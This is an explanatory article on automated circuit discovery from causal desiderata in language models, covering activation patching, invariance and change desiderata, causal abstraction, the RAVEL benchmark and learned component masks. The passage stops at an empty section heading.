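# Automated circuit discovery from causal desiderata

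## Transformer components, subtasks and patching

Automated circuit discovery from causal desiderata is a technique for finding the parts of a neural network that carry out one particular step of its computation. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour through its internal workings. A researcher first writes desiderata, which are statements of how the network's output should change, or stay the same, when those parts receive values from a different input. An optimiser then searches for a small set of parts that satisfies all the desiderata. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) introduced the technique in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* and tried it on a language model doing small sums with variables.

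The networks are transformers, the architecture used by nearly all large language models, and the technique depends on a few facts about how they are built.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model popular with interpretability researchers, has 12 layers, and LLaMA-13B, the 2023 Meta model that Davies and colleagues used, has 40. After the last layer, a language model outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

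At each token position the model maintains a running vector, hundreds of numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts out as an encoding of the token itself, the embedding. Every head and every MLP computes an output and adds it to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate only through it. In the field's shorthand, components "read from" the stream and "write to" it. For a model of two layers, with a for the summed output of a layer's heads and m for the output of its MLP, the stream at the end is

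h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the embedding. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns this sum into logits. The terms do add up, but they are not independent. The heads of layer 2 compute a₂ from h₀ + a₁ + m₁, so a change to a₁ alters everything downstream of it as well. The equation also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, defend the omission as an approximation: for a fixed input, one can fold most of the step into neighbouring weights, and what remains is a single scaling factor.

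An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector from the stream at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at each position up to and including the current one. A softmax turns the matches between the query and each key into weights that sum to one. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current position. An MLP applies the same nonlinear function at each position separately and moves nothing between positions. So if the stream at the last token comes to hold information about an earlier token, such as the number that a prompt assigned to x, attention heads must have carried it there.

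Since every output stays in the stream, a head in layer 3 can directly influence an MLP in layer 30. Researchers therefore draw the model as a directed graph without loops. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from one to another if the output of the first can be part of the input to the second.

A component is any part of the model that can be patched separately (patching is defined below), and researchers choose how large to make it. Davies and colleagues treat each attention head and each MLP as one component, which gives 1,640 in LLaMA-13B. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines newer models, where the same count ranges from 234 for Gemma 2 2B to 1,188 for Qwen3 4B. Splitting the MLPs into individual neurons instead gives between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes. Finer components can be located more precisely but take more computation to search. Researchers can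 also split components by token position, or consider only what each component writes at a single position. Davies and colleagues did the latter, patching only contributions to the final token's residual stream.

### Behaviours, circuits and subtasks

A behaviour is something we can observe the model doing, such as outputting the right number when a prompt gives the values of x and y and asks for x + y. A subtask is one step of the computation behind the behaviour, such as fetching the value of x before adding. The output alone doesn't show that the model works in such steps. Davies and colleagues hypothesise that some components copy the value of x into the final token's stream, where the model then combines it with the value of y.

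A circuit is a subgraph of the model's graph that is claimed to carry out a whole behaviour. The standard example, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), is indirect object identification: GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple algorithm suffices for this: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. One class, the S-inhibition heads, is the set of components for the subtask of discarding the repeated name. These heads act on the queries of the heads that produce the answer, turning their attention away from "John".

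Finding the components that perform a subtask is different from finding the circuit for a whole task. Fetching x is a step in computing both x + y and x − y, so the components that fetch it may belong to both circuits. The circuit for addition must also contain the components that do the adding. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, evaluates the two kinds of search in separate tracks. One track scores methods for finding the components and connections most important for a task, and the other scores methods for finding where the model holds a single variable of a proposed algorithm.

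Some evidence suggests that a circuit for a whole task, at the level of heads and MLPs, reveals little about that task in particular. Li and Subramani extracted such circuits for six tasks in five models by scoring components for importance. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task only slightly more than disabling other tasks' circuits did, by 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with another. The circuits shared most of their components, and an importance score does not distinguish components that matter to one task from those that matter to every task. Circuits of single neurons were far more task-specific, but with the main settings only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples.

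### Patching

Patching replaces a component's activation (the vector it outputs) in one run of the model with the same component's activation from another run. It needs two prompts, the original input and the alternate input.

1. Run the model on the alternate input and store the activation of the chosen component.
2. Run the model on the original input, and when the computation reaches that component, overwrite its activation with the stored one.
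3. Let the rest of the run proceed from the altered stream, and read the output.

Suppose the original prompt sets x = 12 and y = 7 and asks for x + y, and the alternate prompt changes only x, to 45. If the chosen component carries the value of x to where the model adds, the output should change from 19 to 52. If it carries only the fact that the operation is addition, the output should stay at 19. However, a component that carries the finished sum would also produce 52, so one patch is seldom enough to determine what a component does. One can also patch a set of components in the same pair of runs by storing and overwriting all their activations.

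In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), a GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that". Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these to 31.5% and 2.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rose from 0.14 to about 13. To measure how much of this rise passes through a given neuron, Vig and colleagues kept the prompt about the nurse but gave the neuron the activation it has in the prompt about the man. In a related experiment on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, they swapped the attention weights of many heads together and found that ten well-chosen heads produced as large an effect as all 144.

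Vig and colleagues took the idea from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates, for example, a drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin patients take for its side effects. In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, swapped vectors inside a network between inputs to test whether a vector corresponds to a variable in an explicit algorithm. They called this an interchange intervention. If the vector does correspond to the variable, the network's binary output should stay the same after a swap when the variable has equal values in the two inputs, and flip when the values differ.

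Reading the output calls for a number, because a patch often shifts the model towards another answer without making that answer the winner. The usual number is the logit difference, the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of another. Softmax divides both candidates by the same total, which cancels, and so

p(A) / p(B) = exp(logit of A − logit of B)

On the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. GPT-2 small ranked the right name higher in 99.3% of cases but gave it an average probability of only 49%, with the remainder spread over other continuations. In a patching experiment, the natural answers to compare are those to the original and alternate inputs, and Davies and colleagues use that pair. Mueller and colleagues point out that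 the measure and the alternate input largely define the task. If the alternate prompt swaps a name for a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a narrower question than how it produces the name at all.

### Zeros, averages and other inputs

Instead of overwriting a component's output with an activation from another input, a researcher can set it to zero, which is the simplest option. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, possibly because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation of earlier ones as a constant offset. They instead replaced each activation with its average over a reference set of sentences. This removes whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever is constant, so the choice of set determines what information the component loses. Averaging over sentences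 of the Mary-and-John type would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

Both kinds of replacement are ablations, meaning that they switch a component off. Some papers also count them as activation patching, and reserve "interchange intervention" or "resampling ablation" for replacement with activations from another input. The argument for using another input, as Mueller and colleagues report it, is that the component then only takes values it would really take on some prompt. This is true of each component by itself, but inserting a value from one prompt into a run on another can still create a combination of activations that no single prompt produces.

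Replacing activations with zeros sometimes works better than replacing them with activations from other inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) tested its search algorithm on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. The algorithm recovered the known circuits perfectly with zeros but poorly with activations from other inputs.

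Zeroing or averaging a component can show that the output depends on it, but cannot produce a chosen answer such as 52. Patching in an activation from a chosen alternate input supplies specific content, so a hypothesis about the component's role predicts a specific answer. This is the decisive difference between the methods for studying subtasks.

### Tracing a circuit by hand

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by working backwards from the logits. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, using path patching, a variant of patching that alters only the signal along a chosen route. A few heads in the last layers stood out. Three of these raised the score of the right name and attended mostly to that name. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whatever they attend to. They tested this separately by passing the representations of names through each head's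 weights and checking whether the same name came out among the top five logits. It did in over 95% of samples, against less than 20% for an average head. They then repeated the process to find which heads feed the queries of these three.

At each step, a researcher has to decide where to look next and what the attention pattern means. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over the copying only when the regular heads are disabled, so a search that removes one head at a time can miss them. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs largely unexamined.

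Conmy and colleagues found much the same routine in several other papers. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts, a measure and the size of the components, then patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. Conmy and colleagues regard the reliance on human inspection as a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the removal. For the task of completing a year with a later one, it reduced 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small to 68, all of which earlier work had already found by hand. A person still has to work out what each component contributes, and Conmy and colleagues leave automating that step to future research.

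In Davies and colleagues' method, the researcher specifies a role before searching for components, such as copying the value of x to the final token, and derives from it how patching should change the output. The optimiser then searches all 1,640 components together for a set with that effect. The researcher doesn't have to choose which head to test next or infer its role from an attention pattern. The main work is defining the role precisely enough to exclude components with a different function, such as those that write the finished sum.

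## What a causal desideratum specifies

Davies and colleagues specify a role by listing patching experiments and the result each should have. Each experiment is a triple (o, a, t) of an original input, an alternate input and a target. If we patch the components we are looking for from a into a run on o, the model should output t. A desideratum is a set of triples that all express one causal property, for example that the output follows the value of x.

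The optimiser needs a number to minimise. Let C be a set of components, let y be the model's output on o after we patch C with activations from a, and let ℓ(y, t) measure how far y is from t. The loss of C on a desideratum d with n triples is the average

L_d(C) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y, t), where the sum runs over the triples in d

and the loss on a list D of desiderata is

L_D(C) = Σ L_d(C), where the sum runs over the desiderata in D.

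Because each desideratum contributes an average to the total, one with 30 triples counts as much as one with 300. But a set of components can reach a fairly low total by doing very well on one desideratum and poorly on another, so it matters that Davies and colleagues report accuracy on each one separately.

### Three kinds of target

The target can be the model's output on the original input, its output on the alternate input, or a value that matches neither. If the target equals the original output, we have an invariance desideratum, since the patch should not change the output. In the other two cases, we have a change desideratum.

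Patching nothing trivially satisfies an invariance desideratum, and patching everything trivially satisfies a change desideratum whose targets are the alternate outputs, since the model then computes as it would on the alternate input. Using both kinds of desideratum together rules out both solutions. So does a third-value target, because patching nothing gives the original output and patching everything gives the alternate one. Davies and colleagues see their use of patches that should change the output as a difference from ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' circuit-search algorithm, which uses patches only to preserve behaviour.

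In this example, the original prompt sets x = 2 and y = 3 and asks for x + y, and the model outputs 5. Suppose three components matter at the final token: V carries the value of x, Op carries the operation, and A carries the finished answer. We want to find V. The table shows the model's output after we patch each component from each of three alternate prompts.

| Alternate prompt | Output on the alternate | Patch V | Patch Op | Patch A |
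|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4, y = 3, x + y | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| x = 2, y = 3, x − y | −1 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| x = 4, y = 2, x + y | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

With the alternate x = 4, y = 3, the target for V is 7. This excludes Op but not A, which also produces 7. Davies and colleagues ran into this confusion when they used only a change desideratum of this type. Their search returned a cluster of late MLPs, which they suspect write the finished value.

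Flipping the operation excludes A. The alternate prompt now asks for x − y, and only V leaves the output at 5, because x is 2 in both prompts. Davies and colleagues use these two tests, which they call Value Dependence and Operation Invariance. They chose the second because components that addition and subtraction share should copy the same value for either operation.

The alternate x = 4, y = 2 distinguishes all three candidates. Patching V gives 7, which is neither prompt's answer, because the model adds the 4 from the alternate to the 3 from the original. Patching A gives 6, and patching Op leaves 5.

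This triple also catches an error that the other two miss. Suppose the search returns V and a component that carries the value of y. In each of the first two rows, y is 3 in both prompts, so the extra component makes no difference and the two components together pass both tests. In the third row, they give 4 + 2 = 6 instead of 7. If y never varied between original and alternate, only the optimiser's preference for small sets would exclude such extra components.

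Third-value targets have worked on a large model. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories, such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". They hypothesised that the residual stream at the last token first holds a pointer, roughly "the second drink in the story", and only later holds the drink itself. In their alternate story, the characters and objects swap places and the drinks are new, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. Patching the drink from this story into the original run should therefore produce "tea", while patching the pointer should produce "beer", the first drink of the original story and the wrong answer to both prompts. When they replaced the last token's stream one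 layer at a time, the model answered "beer" for layers 34 to 52 and "tea" beyond layer 56. A component that held a finished answer could not have produced "beer", since that is not the answer in either run.

The choice of ℓ matters when the target is a third value. Davies and colleagues push their logit difference towards the alternate answer for a change desideratum and towards the original answer for an invariance desideratum, but this difference does not include the logit of a third answer. Prakash and colleagues instead maximise the target's own logit for every kind of target.

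### Targets as predictions of an algorithm

Each entry in the table depends on reasoning such as "the model adds x and y, so if x becomes 4 and y stays at 3, it should output 7." A high-level causal model makes this reasoning explicit as a small algorithm with named variables, which a researcher proposes as a description of what the network computes. In this example, the variables are X, Y, F (the operation) and S (the result), and the rule is S = F(X, Y).

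We can perform an interchange intervention on the algorithm just as on a network. We run it on the original input but fix one variable to the value it has on the alternate input. With the alternate x = 4, y = 2, fixing X gives 4 + 3 = 7, fixing F gives 2 + 3 = 5, and fixing S gives 6. These are the entries for V, Op and A in the last row. In general, if we are looking for the components that carry a variable X, then

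t = the algorithm's output on o when X has the value it takes on a.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that we know the algorithm completely, so we know its result before we run anything. The experiment compares that result with the network's response, which we don't know in advance.

The theory behind the comparison is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In their terms, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes its value from the other variables. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. A network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables. An alignment assigns to each variable of the algorithm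 its own group of activations and a function that translates the group's state into a value of the variable, and it ignores the remaining activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment if two procedures always agree:

1. Intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result into the algorithm's variables.
2. Translate the intervention first, and then carry it out on the algorithm.

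In the example, the alignment assigns V to X. To apply the definition directly, we would need to know which activation of V stands for 4. With an interchange intervention we don't, because we can run a prompt in which x is 4 and copy V's activation from that run.

Exact agreement is rare, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patching trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. For triples whose targets come from a high-level causal model, this accuracy is the share of triples on which the patched model outputs t. The loss L_D is a smooth substitute that an optimiser can minimise.

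*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes 100% accuracy to mean that the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, and lower accuracy to mean that it does so approximately. A perfect score supports exact abstraction only for the interventions tested, and an experiment samples only a few of the possible pairs of prompts. Geiger and colleagues account for this dependence by including a probability distribution over interventions in their general measure of approximate abstraction. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) similarly concludes that a component's measured importance depends on the joint distribution of original and alternate inputs, so it is not a fixed property of the component.

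The meaning of an accuracy score also depends on the mixture of targets in the test set. A patch with no effect passes every invariance triple but no third-value triples, so it scores 50% on a test set with half of each and zero on third-value triples alone. An accuracy of 55% is therefore 5 points above this baseline on the mixed set and 55 points above it on third-value triples alone.

A search can also fail because the proposed algorithm is wrong. Mueller and colleagues tested whether models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. In 17 + 25 the units add to 12, so the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 it is 0. Patching only the carry from the second sum into the first should change the output from 42 to 32, which is the correct answer to neither sum. None of their methods found activations that reliably behaved this way. The best layer reached 65% in Llama 3.1 8B, and they judged the results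 for Gemma 2 2B to be at chance. They could not tell whether the models have no carry variable or represent it in a form that their methods cannot isolate.

Davies and colleagues do not need to specify a complete algorithm. Their hypothesis about copying x to the final token does not cover how y gets there or how the model adds. They contrast their search for a shared step with related work on alignments, which aims to explain the whole computation from input to output.

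### Cause and isolation in RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests for both change and invariance. It covers five types of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. For each attribute, a method has to find the part of the model's activations that carries only that attribute.

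Suppose a method proposes a part F for the continent. The original prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", the alternate is "Tokyo is a large city", and patching F should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The cause score is the share of such tests that succeed. The original prompt then becomes "People in Paris speak", and patching F should leave the answer as "French". The isolation score is the share of these tests that succeed, averaged over all the other attributes. The benchmark's final score is

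Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Isolation).

Cause is a change desideratum, and isolation is a group of invariance desiderata. The sentence about Tokyo contains no question, so "Asia" is not the model's output on it, and F cannot score by carrying over an answer the model has already computed.

Huang and colleagues patched parts of Llama 2 7B's residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. One of their methods, in the same family as Davies and colleagues' technique, learned a mask over single dimensions of the stream. It scored 52.2% on entities outside its training data when trained on cause alone, and 53.7% when they added isolation to the training loss. The same addition raised the score of a method that learns directions in the stream from 56.5% to 60.1%, the best result for unseen entities. The gains were larger on unseen prompt templates, at 4.1 points for the mask and 8.3 for the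 directions. Without the isolation term, patching the directions learned for a city's continent also changed its time zone in 62% of tests.

Huang and colleagues evaluate on prompts that the model answers correctly, so a patch with no effect would score close to 0 for cause and 100 for isolation, or about 50 overall. On unseen entities, four of the eight entries in their comparison score below that, including sparse autoencoders at 48.6%. (A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once.) Replacing the whole vector scored 40.5%. An average near 50 can come from a patch that changes everything or one that changes nothing, so the cause and isolation scores are more informative separately.

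Results from 2025 were similar. Mueller and colleagues included the country, continent and language of cities in their benchmark, and balanced the prompts so that half of the interventions should change the output. The learned directions did best. For Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged 75% across layers for continent, 63% for language and 58% for country, and reached 83%, 70% and 64% at the best single layers. Replacing the whole vector averaged between 47% and 53%. Doing nothing would again score about 50%, so methods can separate the continent fairly well but the country only slightly.

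The paired test has also become a routine way to grade sparse autoencoders. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) trains a mask that transfers some of Tokyo's features to Paris, then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The two scores, usually averaged into a disentanglement score, have since appeared in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), *AdaptiveK* (2025) and *C²R* (2026). *C²R* proposes a training constraint to stop autoencoders from splitting one concept over several features, and finds that it barely changes the disentanglement score. These papers use the test to compare ways of making features, not to find the components behind a subtask.

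### Attributes that vary together

Every prompt in the x and y example assigns x first. Suppose a component W carries the first number in the prompt, whichever variable it belongs to. Patching W would then give the same output as patching V in all three rows of the table. More triples of this form would not distinguish V from W, and neither would a better optimiser, because the two roles imply the same target every time. An alternate that assigns y first would distinguish them. With y = 6, x = 4 and x + y, patching V gives 4 + 3 = 7 and patching W gives 6 + 3 = 9.

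A list of triples can distinguish two roles only if the roles imply different outputs for at least one pair of prompts. Researchers can check this before patching by running both versions of the algorithm on their prompts and counting the disagreements. Mueller and colleagues warn that a naive choice of alternates can leave out crucial cases. For multiple-choice questions, they include alternates that change both the correct answer's position and the option letters. If a patch transfers the position, the model should output the letter that the original prompt has at the alternate's position. If it transfers the letter, the model should output the alternate's letter.

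Attributes that vary together in the alternates can sometimes be separated. Changing Paris to Tokyo changes both the country and the language, but RAVEL tests them with separate prompts, so a component that carries only one of them would be detectable. Huang and colleagues still found that country and language were hard to separate with all five of their supervised methods, as were latitude and longitude. The methods have different training objectives, so the difficulty probably lies in the model.

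The model may store country and language together, or it may infer the language from the country. The high-level causal model that Mueller and colleagues use for this task treats country, continent and language as separate variables with no influence on one another, so the target remains "French" after a patch moves Paris to Japan. If the network infers the language from the country, patching a component that carries only the country would correctly produce "Japanese", but the component would fail the isolation test. The problem is greater for country and continent, because a country determines its continent. A low isolation score can therefore reflect a bad choice of components or a wrong assumption about how the attributes depend on each other. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in a given model, and regard this as a finding about how the model organises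 its knowledge.

### The hypothesis, the prompts and the targets

On their project page, Davies and colleagues explain that the user chooses the size of the components, defines the desiderata, and generates a dataset that fits them before the optimiser starts. They argue that the method has an advantage over other searches, which locate components without revealing what they do. However, the user supplies the description of the role. The optimiser can return components that fit "copies the value of x", but it cannot generate that description if nobody has thought of it. Whether a good fit proves that the components play this role is a separate question.

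Writing the prompts can be the largest part of the work. Prakash and colleagues wrote a new set of stories because most existing tests of reasoning about beliefs were too hard for the models and lacked pairs of stories that differ in only one element. In one story from BigToM, an existing dataset, someone opens a gate and causes a flood. If the gate stays closed in the alternate version, the rest of the story, including the flood, no longer makes sense. Prakash and colleagues generated their own stories by filling four templates with characters, objects and drinks from fixed lists. They then kept only the examples that the model answered correctly, as Huang and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues also do. Targets from a correct algorithm make little sense where the model gets the answer wrong, but this filter limits the findings to cases where the model answers correctly.

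The targets are the easiest part to automate. Once the hypothesis is written as a program, a computer can run it on any pair of prompts and fill in t. Prakash and colleagues' algorithm for the stories is about 30 lines of pseudocode. A person still has to choose which variables the program contains and which of them influence which others. The search can then begin. In LLaMA-13B, there are 2^1640 possible sets of components.

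## How a mask over components is learned

Even if we consider only sets of exactly ten components, LLaMA-13B has about 4 × 10^25 such sets. A computer that tested a billion sets every second would need more than a billion years to test them all. Testing components one at a time takes only 1,640 patches, and testing every pair takes about 1.3 million, but these tests can miss a larger group whose effect appears only when we patch all of it. Davies and colleagues say on their project page that brute-force patching is slow and often misses components that work together.

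Probably no exact algorithm can solve the general problem efficiently. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that a task very close to satisfying a change desideratum is NP-complete. The task takes a network, one alternate input, several original inputs and a limit k, and requires finding at most k neurons such that patching them from the alternate always produces the alternate's output. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, here mainly the network, and most computer scientists believe that none can.

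Keeping k small doesn't help much. Trying every set of k neurons out of n takes roughly n^k tests, so for k = 10 the number of tests grows with the tenth power of the network's size. A better algorithm's running time would grow as the same low power of n for every k. Adolfi and colleagues show that the task is W[2]-hard, which makes such an algorithm very unlikely, even for shallow networks with small weights. They also rule out efficient approximation in five senses, including approximation guaranteed to come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set.

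It is easy to find a set of neurons that works if the set can be any size and we only need to know one neuron in it whose removal breaks the effect. Since patching no neurons fails and patching all of them succeeds, we can add neurons to the set one by one until the patch starts to work, and the last neuron added is the one we need. The set may still contain hundreds of neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think that ACDC, which removes one connection at a time, is suited to finding such sets, and that this explains why its circuits often contain superfluous parts.

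These proofs concern the worst case in multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units, so they do not show that finding ten heads in a particular trained transformer is hard. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. In practice, researchers use methods that tend to find a small set that works but do not guarantee that it is the smallest.

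### Replacing a choice with a weight

Gradient descent improves a quantity by making many small adjustments, but a component is either patched or not, which leaves nothing to adjust. Davies and colleagues therefore relax the choice. They give each component a weight w between 0 and 1, and the list of all 1,640 weights is the mask. If v is the component's activation in the current run and v_a is its activation on the alternate input, the component passes on

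w·v + (1 − w)·v_a

With w = 1 the component is not patched, and with w = 0 it is fully patched. With w = 0.75 it passes on three quarters of its own activation and one quarter of the alternate's. Some later papers use 1 for a patched component instead, so comparing masks across papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

The optimiser needs to know how the loss L changes when a weight changes. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that the component passes on. By the chain rule,

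∂L/∂w = g · (v − v_a)

One backward pass through the model computes g for every component, so each step adjusts all 1,640 weights together. If a component behaves identically on both inputs, v equals v_a and the derivative is zero, so the triple provides no evidence about whether to patch it. This happens to a component that carries y whenever y has the same value in both prompts.

In these formulas, v is the activation a component computes from a stream that already contains the mixtures from earlier components, so it can differ from the activation in a clean run on the original input. The activation v_a comes from an ordinary run on the alternate input. In the arithmetic example, suppose V, the component that carries x, is fully patched from a prompt in which x is 4. Then A, the component that carries the finished answer, computes 7 without being patched. Its v now equals its v_a, so patching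 A as well has no effect. The effect of patching one component therefore depends on the weights of the others, and the optimiser accounts for this by adjusting all the weights in the same run.

### The algorithm step by step

1. Choose the components and write the desiderata. Set some triples aside for testing.
2. Give each component a starting weight between 0 and 1.
3. Take some triples (o, a, t) from one desideratum.
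4. Run the model on a and store every component's activation v_a.
5. Run the model on o. At each component in turn, compute v from the current stream and pass on w·v + (1 − w)·v_a.
6. Compute the loss for this desideratum and add the sparsity penalty, λ Σ √(1 − w), where the sum runs over all components.
7. Take one optimisation step on the weights w. Leave the model's own parameters unchanged.
8. Clamp the weights: set any w below 0 to 0 and any w above 1 to 1.
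9. Return to step 3 with another desideratum, and continue until the weights settle.
10. Round every w to 0 or 1. The components with w = 0 are the result.
11. Patch these components on the held-out triples and measure the accuracy on each desideratum.

For step 7, Davies and colleagues use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01. An Adam step usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so a component takes on the order of a hundred steps to go from unpatched to fully patched. They alternate between their two desiderata to save memory, since a step on both would require storing intermediate results from more runs. Their dataset has 90 training and 90 test examples. With many more weights than training examples, a mask could fit quirks of the training prompts, so the test in step 11 is essential.

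The loss in step 6 is a logit difference with a sign that depends on the desideratum. Define

Δ = logit of the alternate answer − logit of the original answer

A change desideratum should make Δ large, so its loss is −Δ, and an invariance desideratum should make Δ small, so its loss is +Δ. In the example, the loss is −(logit of 7 − logit of 5) for the change triple and (logit of −1) − (logit of 5) for the invariance triple that flips the operation. Davies and colleagues don't state the order of subtraction, but they maximise the difference for change and minimise it for invariance, which would train the mask to do the reverse of what they want if the order were the opposite.

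A logit difference has no limit, so a mask can lower the total loss without correcting the desideratum it fails. For example, raising Δ from 5 to 8 on a change triple that already succeeds lowers the loss by 3. Lowering Δ from 2 to −1 on an invariance triple reduces the loss by the same amount, but it also turns a wrong answer into a right one.

### Eight possible sets in the arithmetic example

Three components give only eight sets, few enough to check by hand. The component Op carries the operation. The original prompt again has x = 2 and y = 3 and asks for x + y. The alternate prompt changes x to 4 in the change triple and asks for x − y in the invariance triple. If the patched set includes A, the output is always the alternate's answer, because A overrides V and Op.

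| Patched components | Output on the change triple (target 7) | Output on the invariance triple (target 5) | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 | invariance |
| V | 7 | 5 | both |
| Op | 5 | −1 | neither |
| A | 7 | −1 | change |
| V, Op | 7 | −1 | change |
| V, A | 7 | −1 | change |
| Op, A | 7 | −1 | change |
| V, Op, A | 7 | −1 | change |

Six of the eight sets satisfy the change desideratum. Two satisfy the invariance desideratum, and only {V} satisfies both.

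If we had only the change desideratum and used the sparsity penalty to choose among the six sets, the penalty would eliminate the four larger ones but could not separate {V} from {A}, because each contains one component. The optimiser would settle on one of them for reasons unrelated to the role we had in mind, such as the starting weights or how strongly each component affects the logits. In Davies and colleagues' experiment, the search with only the change desideratum returned ten components, as did the search with both desiderata, so the size of the set did not show that the two searches had found different things.

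The penalty is more useful when a wrong set contains the right set plus extra components. In the third-value triple, for example, the alternate prompt has x = 4 and y = 2, and the target is 7. Both {V} and {V, Op} produce 7 because both prompts use addition. The penalty correctly selects {V}. In LLaMA-13B, it likewise removes the many components that make no difference to any of the triples.

However, a preference for small sets can also remove components that do have the role. Suppose two heads both carry the value of x, and patching either one is enough to change the answer. The smallest successful set contains only one head, so the search may leave out the other. More generally, several masks may fit the same triples equally well.

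### How the penalty favours few components

The most direct penalty, L0 regularisation, would add a fixed amount for every component that is patched at all. Like the original choice, it has no gradient the optimiser can follow, because it jumps as soon as a component is slightly patched and is flat everywhere else. The usual substitute, L1, is proportional to the patched share, u = 1 − w. Davies and colleagues use ℓ0.5, which lies between the two. They don't write out the formula, but since w = 1 means "not patched", a penalty that discourages patching has to grow with u. In its usual form, ℓ0.5 adds the square root of u for each component.

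Suppose that two heads each carry part of the value of x, and that the model's answer changes once the patched fractions of the two heads add up to 0.8. The mask can patch each head by 0.4, or patch one head by 0.8 and the other not at all. The L1 penalty is 0.8 in both cases. The ℓ0.5 penalty is 2√0.4, or about 1.26, for the split patch and √0.8, or about 0.89, for the concentrated one, so it favors patching only one head.

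For a patched share u, the slope of the √u penalty is 1/(2√u), which is 5 at u = 0.01 and 0.5 at u = 1. The penalty therefore pushes harder on barely patched components than on fully patched ones. L1 pushes equally on both, so it also pulls useful components away from full patching. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) describes this unwanted shrinkage and shows that it weakens as the exponent falls below 1 and disappears at 0.

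Because the slope is steep near zero, the gradient of the loss must be very large to bring back a component that has drifted to being unpatched, so an early mistake can become permanent. One remedy is to introduce the penalty late. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021), which learns masks with a different penalty, keeps the penalty's strength at zero for the first quarter of training, raises it steadily over the next half and then holds it constant.

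The strength λ controls how many components end up in the final set. With the formula above, fully patching a component adds a penalty of λ, so the component stays in the set only if patching it, given the rest of the mask, reduces the loss by more than λ. A small λ lets in components with minor effects, while a large one excludes even some that the behaviour needs. No value of λ is correct in itself. Davies and colleagues trained masks at several strengths and chose λ = 0.03, which gave about ten components, roughly the smallest number that scored well on both desiderata. With fewer components, patching often failed to change the answer. They used the held-out problems to make this choice, so the chosen mask's accuracy on those problems is probably a little higher than it would be on new ones.

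### What fractions and rounding can distort

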